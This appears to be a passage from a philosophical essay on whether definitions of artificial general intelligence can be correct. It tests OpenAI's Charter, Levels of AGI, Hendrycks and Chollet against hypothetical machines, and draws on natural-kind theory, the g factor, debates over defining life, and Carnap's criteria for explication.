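The table below applies four definitions to five possible machines. The first has exactly the abilities of an average adult, and the second has exactly those of a ten-year-old child. The third is a version of Block's lookup machine that stores expert responses for all the work people do at a computer. The fourth is superb at mathematics but can't learn anything after its training. The fifth is a collection of narrow programs behind one chat window, with a switchboard that passes each request to the right one.

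For *Levels of AGI*, the table uses the "Competent" grade, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says matches most earlier ideas of AGI. Chollet's definition has no threshold, so the table adds the requirement that a system learn new skills as efficiently as an average adult. The column on what most people would say is guesswork that a survey could correct.

| Machine | Would most people call it AGI? | OpenAI's Charter | *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet, with a threshold |
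|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult's abilities | Probably | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Child's abilities | Unclear | No | No | No | Probably |
| Lookup machine | No, once they knew how it worked | Yes, if its responses beat most workers' | Yes | Yes, if its responses cover all ten areas | No |
| Superb at mathematics, cannot learn | Probably not | No | No | No | No |
| Narrow programs, one interface | Unclear | Yes, if they cover most paid work | Yes, if they cover enough tasks, including learning new ones | Yes, if they cover all ten areas | Only if the collection gains new skills efficiently |

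The Charter's definition is the furthest from what people mean. It excludes a machine that can do whatever an average adult can, because an average adult doesn't outperform people at most jobs, and it includes the lookup machine. *Levels of AGI* has a similar difficulty. An average adult has learned one or two trades and is unskilled at the rest, so their abilities would be graded "Emerging", the grade that ChatGPT received in 2023. Legg and Hutter's formula, which isn't in the table, would also give a high score to the lookup machine. It counts only the rewards an agent earns, so a large enough lookup table that copied everything a brilliant agent did would score almost as well as the agent.

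Chollet's definition handles the lookup machine best, because everything the machine can do was there from the start. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same result with a different measure, the logarithm of the number of inputs a system can handle divided by the number of bits the system takes up. A table needs a new entry for every new input, so its score approaches zero as it grows.

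Agreement about the mathematical system doesn't help anyone choose among the definitions. The collection of narrow programs is a more interesting case, because it is hard to predict whether people would call it AGI. Someone who mainly wants work done might, while someone who wants to understand intelligence might think it only routes tasks to separate programs. If speakers divide like that, a definition that gives a firm answer either way is more precise than the way people use the term.

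### Definitions that exclude most people

The blog post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* uses the first row of the table to argue that a definition of general intelligence is incorrect if most people don't meet it. Its reasoning is that people are the standard examples of general intelligence, and a correct definition of a term applies to its standard examples.

The post mainly criticizes the requirement that an AGI be able to do anything a human can do. Taken literally, this requires the combined abilities of Einstein, the best surgeon and the best novelist, a standard that perhaps no single person has ever met. It objects that people present AGI as a human-level milestone and then call it distant because machines fall short of a standard that almost no human reaches. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author of the *Nature* essay, similarly told Erika Johnson, who was writing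 for the University of California, that people imagine an AGI must know everything and solve every problem, "but no individual human can do that".

One commenter replied that a definition which includes most humans is the bad one, because people had read for years that AGI might kill everybody and will think of that when they hear the term. The author answered that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence, which already has its own name.

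The commenter is right that a phrase needn't mean what its parts suggest (many blackboards are green), so "AGI" could have come to mean something more than general intelligence in a machine. Some evidence suggests it has. Dictionary.com's page on *AGI* quotes the Wall Street Journal explaining the term in April 2026 as "AI that is smarter than humans". Agüera y Arcas told Musser that some people who say "AGI" mean superintelligence, while others are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. If these uses are common enough, anyone who thinks usage determines whether a definition is correct can't dismiss them all as misuse. So the argument from excluded humans works well against a definition of general intelligence, but less well against a report of what people now mean by "AGI".

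Another commenter noticed that we reasonably expect an AGI to do more than the average person can. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but we would expect an AGI to play a passable game. This commenter suggested comparing the machine with a median human who has had a month's training in the task. That seems a good fix, because the standard is higher than what untrained people can do but includes nothing an ordinary person couldn't learn.

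It still relies on the idea of a typical human, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) denies that "human" gives a clear standard, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and the tools they have. The same problem arose in an older survey of experts, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Asked about machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human, one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was, but was persuaded to answer anyway. A vague standard leaves some cases in doubt, but it doesn't make a definition correct if every human clearly fails to meet it.

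### What the public hears

People can stipulate a definition that departs from usage, but their listeners may not know that they have done so. In *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng, who teaches and writes about machine learning, gives the example of defining a robot as self-aware if it can recognise itself in a mirror. Such a robot isn't very hard to build. About ten years before Ng wrote, one passed the mirror test, and journalists announced that robots were now self-aware. Readers who had never heard of the definition understood "self-aware" in its usual sense. Ng expects the same to happen with AGI. A company could choose a definition that is easy to meet, build a system that meets it, and leave the public believing that it had built what they call AGI.

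Ennis met a small case of this. He asked a school principal whether his son's aptitude test was valid, meaning whether it measured what it was supposed to measure. She told him it was quite valid, because it had a "reliability" of 0.94. But psychologists who design tests use "reliability" to mean only that a test gives consistent scores, and a test can be consistently wrong. The principal had mistakenly read the technical word in its everyday sense. Ennis suggested that psychologists call the property "consistency" instead. As a similar precaution, the expert survey used a new term, "high-level machine intelligence", because "artificial general intelligence" would have associated its questions with particular groups and opinions.

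None of this makes a low-bar definition incorrect, but it does mean that an announcement can mislead people even though it is true by the speaker's own definition. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Ng describes school pupils who avoid subjects they think AGI will soon make pointless, and chief executives who plan investments on the same assumption.

Ng's reports show how hard it is to determine what the public means by AGI. In the earlier letter, he said he believed that most people think of it as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In January 2026, he wrote that the public expects computers as intelligent as people, able to do "most or all" knowledge work. A machine that could do 90% of knowledge work might meet the later description but would fail the earlier one.

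Ng also proposed a test to match the popular idea of AGI. A judge gives the machine several days of work to do through a computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, and the machine passes if it does as well as a skilled human. Ng is probably right that most people would expect an AGI to pass. But a machine that only looked up stored responses would also pass if it had enough of them to cover those days, so passing the test can't be all that people mean by the term.

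### When speakers disagree or are confused

An obvious difficulty is that people may not use "AGI" in any single way. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about whether AGI has arrived to people using different definitions without saying so. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, has collected some of these definitions. Pennachin and Goertzel once wanted a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", which few people would now require. Toner's favourite comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and includes "the thing everyone else is talking about". He was joking, but many people probably do use the word that way and rely on others to know what it means. Relying on others works for "elm", because botanists can tell an elm from a beech, but it works less well when the experts disagree.

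Dictionaries handle divided usage by listing several senses and sometimes dating them. Ennis also allows a report of a single speaker's usage, such as "By 'silly', she means good". A definition of AGI could likewise be correct for OpenAI's staff in 2018 and incorrect for newspaper readers in 2026. This is a fair answer, but if two people each describe their own group's usage correctly, neither has shown the other to be wrong about whether Astra is AGI.

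Even people who share a language may react differently to strange cases. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, concedes that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it, but tries to refute it. If researchers one day wrote a program that models a human mind, a computer could work out the program's replies in every possible hour-long conversation and store them in a table. No programmer would have thought up any of them. McDermott sees such a table as an optimised, shorter-lived version of the same program, so if the program was intelligent, it is hard to see why the table isn't. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also disagrees with Block, but for a different reason. It attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner workings.

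McDermott's version weakens the verdict, because Block relied on the idea that all the cleverness belonged to the programmers. But disagreement about one remote case doesn't put every case in doubt. A definition that counted pocket calculators as generally intelligent would still be wrong. Where speakers are divided, it is natural to conclude that the word is vague there.

The lookup machine may also be physically impossible. Block put the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences at 10^15, though he admitted that the figure was arbitrary. There would then be (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations of a hundred such sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* calculates that the table would need 10^400 entries even for conversations of only a hundred words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000.

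Block replied that he was attacking a claim about what "intelligent" means, and that such a claim has to hold in every possible case, including those that physics forbids. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, agree that the lookup machine would refute Turing if he had been defining "think", but they believe that he was only proposing a test that works in the actual world. Likewise, a laboratory that wants to recognise an AGI when it builds one can safely ignore a table larger than the universe, but someone who claims to report what "AGI" means can't.

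Speakers may also be confused. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out that AI researchers borrowed the word "intelligence" from ordinary language, where it never had a settled meaning. But a definition can correctly report how people use a word even if they are confused. A historian can accurately define "phlogiston" as the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, although no such substance exists. Similarly, a definition could report exactly what people mean by "AGI" even if Gopnik is right that there is no general intelligence for a machine to have.

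People may also intend the facts to determine what a word applies to, an idea Block took from Putnam. A lump of metal can look like gold, pass every ordinary test, and turn out not to be gold. If "intelligence" works the same way, a survey of speakers could establish that they mean whatever it is in people that lets them think and learn, but it couldn't establish what that is.

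## The view that a definition is correct if it describes a real kind of thing

On this view, general intelligence is a real thing that people have, so a definition of AGI is correct if it describes that thing and incorrect if it doesn't, whatever speakers believe. In the same way, every English speaker could accept a mistaken definition of gold, and finding the mistake would take chemistry rather than a survey of speakers.

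### How everyone can be wrong about a kind

Locke thought that gold has a real essence, its hidden constitution, but that our words could not refer to it. He held that we sort things by our ideas of them, and that it is an abuse of language to suppose a name stands for an essence nobody knows.

Kripke and Putnam argued in the 1970s that words such as "gold" name natural kinds, which are groupings that exist whatever we call them and whose members share some underlying structure or cause. Kripke imagined that gold was really blue and only looked yellow because of a peculiarity of the atmosphere around gold mines. If we found this out, we would conclude that gold is blue, not that there is no gold.

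Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750 nobody could have told XYZ from water. Putnam held that the English word "water" didn't apply to XYZ even then, because people use the word for certain samples, such as the stuff in the local river, and for whatever is the same liquid as those samples. Whether two liquids are the same depends on what they are made of. So if everybody in 1750 had defined water as the clear liquid that quenches thirst, they would all have been wrong, and asking them what they meant wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

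Alchemists came close to a mistake like this when they called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or strong water. Mariscal, in *Life*, takes the example from the philosopher Carol Cleland. The name would be a good one if the essence of water were its power to dissolve things, but it took a theory of molecules to show that nitric acid isn't a kind of water.

Many words don't name a real kind. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining ‘Life’*, contrast "water" with "bachelor", since bachelors have no hidden nature for scientists to find. A word can also seem to name one kind when it doesn't. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people didn't distinguish until they had chemical analysis and microscopes. The view therefore works for general intelligence only if it has a single underlying nature, as water does.

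If general intelligence is a real kind of thing, as water is, the lack of an AGI matters less than it seems to. Scientists knew by the early twentieth century that a diamond is a crystal of carbon atoms arranged in a particular way, but nobody could reliably make one until the 1950s. In between, they could correctly define an artificial diamond without having one, because they could check the definition against natural diamonds. Similarly, "artificial general intelligence" may not apply to anything yet, but people could serve as the natural example.

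An artificial diamond has to be made of the same material as a natural one, but an artificial heart only has to pump blood. AGI is presumably more like the heart, since hardly anyone requires it to have neurons. That weakens the comparison, because an AGI and a person would have to share something other than their material to belong to the same kind. This might be a way of learning, but it isn't obvious that any one such thing explains how people learn so many trades.

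### The general factor in people and machines

The best-known evidence that there is one such thing comes from mental tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one sort of test tend to do well on the others too, even when the tests seem to have little in common. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, g, which is roughly the single score that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in all the tests. If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, the share of the variation that one such score can cover is

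(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For ten tests with a correlation of 0.45, that comes to about half. In real studies of people, it is usually 40 to 50 per cent.

Almost everyone accepts that scores on different mental tests correlate, but the cause is disputed. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes two things that people call g, the statistical summary and a capacity in the mind that makes the tests correlate. Spearman believed in such a capacity and thought of it as mental energy, while later researchers have proposed the speed of the brain or a particular network in it. But Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern could arise without any general capacity. If each test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests share some of them, their scores will correlate. Another theory is that abilities help one another grow, as reading improves a child's vocabulary and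 a better vocabulary makes reading easier. If one of these accounts is right, g is less like gold than like a price index, which summarizes prices but doesn't cause them.

Even if g has a single cause, using it to define AGI is also a problem because g describes how people differ from one another. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, test scores wouldn't correlate and there would be no general factor, though people could still learn to be plumbers or surgeons. Somebody who wants to build a machine that can learn such jobs wants the ability all these people share, which g doesn't measure.

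Language models show the same pattern, more strongly than people do. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models. Krakauer found one that accounts for 90 per cent, though with only 19 models and five tests.

Strong correlations between models' scores on different tests do not show that the models have the general ability that people have. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything because companies work on everything at once. Similarly, the cameras, screens and processors of mobile phones all improved over twenty years, so their quality must correlate very strongly across all the phones ever sold, but no single underlying property accounts for all three. Krakauer adds that testing models differs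 from testing people because the models learn from much the same text, and because their makers know the tests and aim at them.

The correlation between models' scores on different tests may also be weakening. Using four tests, Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. The first figure rests on eight models and the second on four, so the drop could easily be an accident of which models had complete scores. Still, a real drop wouldn't be surprising, because engineers, unlike parents, might unintentionally produce something that is brilliant at algebra but can't remember yesterday.

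Gignac and Szodorai have proposed that "AGI" should refer to the correlation itself. Psychologists find general intelligence in people at every level of ability, so they see no reason why artificial general intelligence should require human-level ability. Their position is consistent and follows the psychologists' sense of the term better than any of the AI companies' definitions. But it makes AGI a pattern across many systems, including weak ones, so it doesn't address the question people have in mind when they ask whether a particular system, such as Astra, is AGI.

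### Whether any intelligence is general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. For example, he said we play chess badly because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

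Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but his claim was about what a brain could learn in principle. A Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute anything computable if it has enough time and memory, and Hassabis thinks that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess at all.

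LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but argue that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we call the chess champion Magnus Carlsen good at chess because we compare him with other people, while an ordinary programmer can now write a program that beats him. They also accuse their opponents of circular reasoning for defining generality by what humans can do and then holding humans up as the model of it.

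Hassabis's defence seems too generous to be useful in a definition. A home computer from the 1980s would also be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. People are impressive because of how much they learn with the memory they have. But LeCun's standard is impossibly high. A general practitioner can't treat every disease, and a general store stocks only a tiny fraction of all possible goods, but "general" is accurate for both because they cover a wide range of what people come in for. If "general" means something like that in a definition of intelligence, people qualify. The question is then what range a machine has to cover.

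*The Relativity of AGI*, from January 2026, treats this question mathematically. It starts from the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose a program is given the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next one. Of all the possible sequences that begin this way, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so every rule for guessing is right half the time on average. A program can do better only if the sequences it is actually given have some pattern that suits its way of guessing.

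*The Relativity of AGI* therefore never calls an agent A general without further description. It writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is a set of tasks, μ gives the probability of each task coming up, Π measures how well the agent does, and B is its budget of time, memory and data. One of the nine conditions is breadth. For a task τ drawn according to μ,

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

which means that the agent must reach the score θ on all but a small fraction δ of what comes up. The proof that generality is relative is then very short. Take one task that the agent does well and another that it does badly, and set the pass mark between them. In a world that contains only the task it does well the agent can pass, and in a world that contains only the other it can't.

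The paper also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being general, but its proof doesn't support this. The proof requires moving more than δ of the probability onto a task that the system fails. If a system may fail 5 per cent of the time and never fails on the present mix, more than 5 per cent of the mix has to change before the system stops being general.

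The relativity itself is harder to dispute, but it doesn't make generality unreal. Sugar is soluble in water and not in oil. Calling a substance "soluble" is incomplete without a solvent in mind, but whether sugar dissolves in water doesn't depend on us, and chemists have found out why it does. A definition of AGI could similarly be incomplete until somebody specifies the tasks, and then be right or wrong about what makes a system good at them. Legg and Hutter's formula specifies them by giving simple environments the most weight, while most other definitions use the tasks that people do. However, chemistry doesn't determine which solvent to care about, and the study of intelligence probably won't determine which tasks to care about.

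### One example

Biologists have had a similar difficulty defining life, and have argued about it for longer. Cleland and Chyba find counterexamples to each of the usual definitions. If life is whatever takes in matter and energy to keep itself going, fire seems to be alive. One popular definition of life is "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution", but this would exclude mules, which are sterile and can't evolve.

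A bad definition of life could mislead the search for it. In 1976 the two Viking landers tested the soil of Mars for microbes, and one experiment gave a result that, according to the head of the biology team, would almost certainly have counted as evidence of life if there had been no other data. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists decided that the result had a chemical cause. That second instrument wasn't meant to detect life, and was used that way only because people assumed that if there was life, the instrument would find organic molecules. Cleland and Chyba note that it would apparently have missed a million bacterial cells in a gram of soil.

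They argued in 2002 that biology lacks a theory of living things. Until it has one, people trying to define life will keep arguing about which of its visible properties matter, like people who tried to define water before anyone knew about molecules. *Can we define 'life'?*, from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes a later book chapter in which they added that nobody can generalise from a single example. All known life has a common origin and builds its proteins from the same twenty amino acids, so from Earth alone we can't tell whether life has to use them or our ancestors just happened to.

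Human intelligence raises the same doubt. For this purpose, billions of people amount to one example, because they share an ancestry, a kind of brain and a long childhood. They all sleep, forget things and have feelings about what they are doing. Some of these traits may be necessary for general intelligence and some are surely accidents, but studying more people won't show which are which. The ten areas that Hendrycks and colleagues test come from research on people, so they could include some accidents. Studying other animals helps a little. Ilić and Gignac cite evidence of a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer, though those animals are our relatives too.

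Even if Brockman and Huang are right that an AGI already exists, language models may not supply the missing second example, because they learned from text that people wrote. If a model and a person turn out to reason in the same way, that could be because any general intelligence must, or because the model learned it from human text. Similarly, biologists would learn much less about life from a microbe on Mars if it had arrived on a rock from Earth.

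Cleland's (2012) remedy in *Life without definitions* is to look for more examples of life without waiting for a definition. She suggests that scientists use tentative criteria and pay most attention to whatever fits them badly. Researchers could likewise investigate AI systems as strange cases before anyone decides what to call them, though this wouldn't produce a correct definition soon.

In *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life*, Edouard Machery argues that defining life is either impossible or pointless. Defining the everyday concept is impossible, he argues, because psychologists have found that everyday concepts don't consist of definitions, and no definition will match the judgments people make with them. Scientists can define a scientific concept of life, but different sciences will define it differently. Researchers on the origin of life need a definition loose enough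 to include very simple things. Researchers who write self-copying programs and hope to call them alive need a strict one, or the claim will mean nothing. There is no standard outside these fields for deciding which of them really studies life.

Both halves of the argument apply easily to AGI. The everyday concept seems no tidier than that of life, and an economist who studies wages may want a different concept of general intelligence from a psychologist who studies how children learn. Machery still insists that a scientific definition can be true or false, like "water is H2O", and isn't a stipulation. His objection is that there would be too many correct definitions. That should discourage anyone who wants the single meaning of "AGI", but a psychologist's definition could still be wrong about what psychologists study.

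Others think Machery gave up too early. Bich and Green argue in *Is defining life pointless?* (2016) that definitions of life are useful in particular lines of research even if nobody ever finds necessary and sufficient conditions. In *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term ‘life’* (Primordial Scoop, 2022), Cleland accepts that scientists may one day discover that life isn't a natural kind, as they did with jade. But the failure to define life doesn't establish that. Gopnik and LeCun may likewise be right that there is no such thing as general intelligence, but the long quarrel over how to define it isn't evidence for their view, since people also quarrelled over how to define water.

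### Things that people make

Gold existed before anybody had a word for it, whereas an AGI will exist only if somebody makes one, and some philosophers think this affects who can be wrong about what the thing is. Amie Thomasson argues in *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003) that the makers of an artefact can't be completely mistaken about what it is, as chemists can be about gold, because the makers' concept settles what it is. In her view, a thing is a chair only if somebody largely succeeded in making what they meant to make, and what they meant largely matches what earlier makers of chairs, if there were any, had in mind. Archaeologists can still be completely mistaken about what an ancient tool was, because they didn't make it.

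Putnam had disagreed, because he thought that even "pencil" works like "water", so that we could discover that pencils are living organisms. That may be conceivable, but it is hard to believe that pencil-makers could have been wrong about what a pencil has to be.

If AGI is an artefact in Thomasson's sense, its first makers have no earlier concept to match, so their own concept determines what AGI is. A definition that OpenAI wrote in 2018 then couldn't be wholly wrong about whatever OpenAI later builds. But if another company builds something with a different concept in mind, it will have made a different kind of thing, and each company will be right about the kind it made.

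Thomasson's account also rules out making an AGI by accident. Suppose a company tries to build a translation program and ends up with a machine that can learn any trade as readily as a person does. Nobody there intended to make an AGI, so on this account the machine isn't one. That seems wrong, since most people would say the company had built an AGI without meaning to. If they are right, a machine is an AGI because of what it is like, whatever its makers intended.

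The way companies build AI makes such an accident easier to imagine. A carpenter decides where each leg of a chair goes, whereas the engineers behind a language model choose its general design, training text and training goal, then test the result to find out what it can do. Brewers were in a similar position for thousands of years. They could hardly have been mistaken about the purpose of beer, but they did not know that living yeast made the alcohol.

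Some things that people make are natural kinds. Physicists first identified the element technetium in 1937, in a sample from a particle accelerator. It was artificial, but its properties didn't depend on what the physicists wanted, any more than gold's do. Similarly, "artificial" may describe only where an AGI comes from, and "general intelligence" may name something that its makers can misunderstand.

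### Words that group things badly

A definition could also be wrong in a way that doesn't require general intelligence to have a hidden essence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning and founded the forum LessWrong, listed ways a definition can fail in *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong* (2008). He invented the word "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair. If green-eyed people are no more likely than others to have black hair, and wiggins have nothing else in common, then you learn nothing beyond the definition when you hear that someone is a wiggin, even though nobody can call the definition false. "Bird" is a better word because someone who hears that an animal has feathers can guess that it lays eggs.

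In *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that people group things for different reasons, so two people can classify whales differently without either being mistaken about whales. He imagined telling King Solomon that whales aren't fish. Solomon's officials need to know who should hunt an animal and with what equipment, so it makes sense for them to group whales with fish, which are also caught from boats. A biologist who cares about ancestry will group whales with mammals.

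Zack Davis, another writer on LessWrong, thought that people were using this argument to justify too much. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), he accepted that our purposes affect which properties we want to predict. Once we have chosen those properties, however, facts about the world determine which grouping predicts them well. Solomon can group whales with fish because his hunters really do need boats and harpoons. But if he did it to flatter the fishermen, and then expected whales to have gills, he would be wrong about whales.

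Davis's argument seems stronger, and Alexander's example doesn't really conflict with it. An employer may reasonably group machines by the paid work they can do, and a researcher by how they learn. But an employer who hears that a machine is "AGI" will probably also expect it to learn next year's work, as a person who could do all of this year's work would. The office machine that retains nothing from one session to the next would disappoint that employer, even though it meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter. If most machines that meet the definition have the same limitation, the definition groups machines badly even for the employer's purpose. Researchers can start to find out before anyone builds an AGI, by checking whether today's models that do more kinds of work are also better at learning new kinds.

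## The view that definitions are only better or worse: Carnap's four criteria

A definition can group machines badly without being false. Carnap took roughly this view of any attempt to make a vague concept exact. In a passage quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026), he wrote that to ask whether such a definition is "right or wrong makes no good sense", because the question has no clear-cut answer. We can ask only whether the new concept is satisfactory, and whether it is more so than its rivals. On this view no definition of AGI is correct, but some are better than others, and people can argue about which are better before anyone builds an AGI.

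### Replacing a vague concept

An explication replaces a vague concept with an exact one, which must meet four requirements to a sufficient degree: similarity to the original, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) explains them with one of Carnap's examples, the replacement of "warmer" with "temperature".

"Warmer", in the old sense, depends on how things feel. Temperature is similar enough to replace it in most cases, since the thing that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. But a steel railing and a wooden bench left outside overnight have the same temperature, though the railing feels much colder. Carnap allowed considerable differences of this kind. Temperature is also exact, because there are explicit rules for applying it with a thermometer. It is fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful for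 stating many general laws (or theorems, in mathematics), such as the law relating the temperature of a gas to its pressure and volume. It is also simple, though Carnap considered this the least important criterion and wanted only as much simplicity as the others permit.

The set-theoretic definition of the ordered pair, {{x}, {x, y}}, shows how little a mismatch with ordinary use can matter. In 1914 the mathematician Norbert Wiener used a different set, {{{x}, ∅}, {{y}}}, where ∅ is the set with no members. An ordered pair can't be both, since they are different sets. But each does what mathematicians need an ordered pair to do, so nobody has to determine which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that an explication has to preserve a concept's function but need not preserve its earlier meaning.

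A definition of AGI could be acceptable despite a mismatch in the same way. The definition in OpenAI's Charter excludes a machine with all the abilities of an average adult, which is a serious objection if the Charter was meant to report what people mean. Carnap would consider this a drawback, but perhaps an acceptable one if the definition served its purpose well. However, people who talk about AGI, unlike mathematicians who use ordered pairs, don't agree about what the concept is for.

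Carnap found something similar with probability. Writers on the subject had long attacked one another's definitions, so he asked what vague concept each had started from. He concluded that there were two: how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. Neither concept could substitute for the other, so a good definition of one did not compete with a good definition of the other. Some disputes about AGI look like this. The Charter starts from the idea of a machine that can take over people's work, and Chollet starts from the idea of a quick learner. Each definition might be the best replacement for its own starting concept, in which case it would be a mistake to rank them.

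### Wang's definition of intelligence

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang applied the four requirements to definitions of AI. He wanted a working definition, one that sets a goal for research, rather than a dictionary definition. He thinks the dictionary meaning of "AI" is whatever AI researchers have been doing, which may help a journal editor decide what to publish but would lead a research project "into chaos".

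Wang sorted the existing definitions by the respect in which they require a machine to resemble a person.

| What the machine must share with people | Wang's main objection |
|---|---|
| The structure of the brain | Too human: building something that flies is a different goal from building something that flies like a bird |
| Behaviour, as in the Turing test | Too human: an intelligent alien would fail |
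| The ability to solve hard problems | No good way to say which problems need intelligence |
| A list of functions, such as reasoning and learning | Researchers build each function separately, and the pieces don't fit together |
| A general principle of rational action | Many people doubt that anything so messy follows one principle |

The objection about hard problems is probably the most relevant to AGI. If a problem counts as needing intelligence only until a computer solves it, AI becomes "whatever hasn't been done yet", but if every problem counts, all software is AI. Wang adds that a program can solve many problems perfectly by checking every possibility, which people don't usually consider intelligent.

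His own definition of intelligence, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", belongs in the last row. "Insufficient" here means that the system has limited speed and memory, that new tasks can arrive at any moment with deadlines, and that the tasks can be about anything, so some will be beyond its present skills. To adapt is to use past experience to predict what is coming and to decide how to spend limited time. A system that learns sensibly from its past has adapted even if it then fails because the world has changed.

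Under Wang's definition, people and many animals have intelligence, but a program with a fixed procedure has none, even if it always gives the right answer. Wang counts this as a good fit with how people use the word. He also thinks the definition is fruitful, because it guided the design of his own reasoning program, NARS. NARS works out each problem as it comes, with whatever beliefs and time it has, instead of running a method written for that type of problem, as an ordinary program would.

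Wang noted that the requirements conflict, because a simpler or more exact definition is often less like the original concept. He didn't claim that his own definition was best on every requirement. Choosing a definition is therefore a compromise, based on a "weighted sum" of the scores on each requirement, and different researchers will choose different weights. He concluded that no working definition of AI is correct, though some are better than others.

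### The same criteria, different verdicts

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several commentaries on Wang's article in 2020, and two of them disagree about how exact his definition is. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, found that it fails on exactness because nobody can tell what "adapt to its environment" requires without reading the two and a half pages of explanation that follow. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, thought it did well on exactness and on the other three requirements.

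Crosby and Shevlin still wanted to change the definition, because it seemed to leave out some intelligent creatures. A bee navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light when the sky is overcast, and a running record of its own speed and direction. It has so many ways to navigate that it rarely lacks knowledge. They call such a system a Resilient Expert. The opposite is a Fragile Genius, such as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get dressed or fed. They suspect that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since few of us could find food or treat an injury without society. To cover both cases, they would give success at difficult tasks a larger part in the definition.

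Wang's article partly answers this. He says that insufficiency describes a system's situation as a whole, so it doesn't matter that a bee has all it needs for one task. Crosby and Shevlin had seen this, and replied that a system could have ample knowledge in every domain and still be intelligent. Wang could also point to the word "capacity" in his full definition. An expert who has learned so much that nothing is a surprise may still be able to adapt but have no occasion to. That seems right for a person. It doesn't help with a machine that knows everything it will ever need and couldn't learn anything else, but Wang would be happy to call that machine unintelligent. The composer is an easier case for him, since trying to adapt is enough, even if the attempt fails.

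Rapaport, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, thinks one-sentence definitions suit dictionaries and quick overviews, but that real understanding takes something much longer, such as a textbook or an encyclopedia article. His own short definition is "computational cognition", the study of how much of cognition a computer could carry out. Wang had ruled out words like "cognition" as too vague. Rapaport replied that making them exact is part of the field's work, one aspect of cognition at a time. If he is right, exactness comes from research, and it is unreasonable to demand much exactness at the start.

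Stone also objected to the search for one definition. He accepts that a working definition can focus a person's research, but he wants the field to have many of them, because each picks out different features of intelligence to investigate. He worries that a narrow definition will be used to dictate what "counts" as AI. For the field as a whole, he prefers a loose description he helped write in 2016, of AI as a science and a set of technologies inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act. That description is very inexact by Carnap's standards, though it may be exact enough for deciding who belongs in a university department.

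Chen, of the University of Tokyo, used Wang's method and reached a different result. He compared six definitions of intelligence: what IQ tests measure, the ability to solve complex problems, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency, and the ability to predict. He prefers a version of the last, in which intelligence combines predicting the future accurately with being able to benefit from the predictions.

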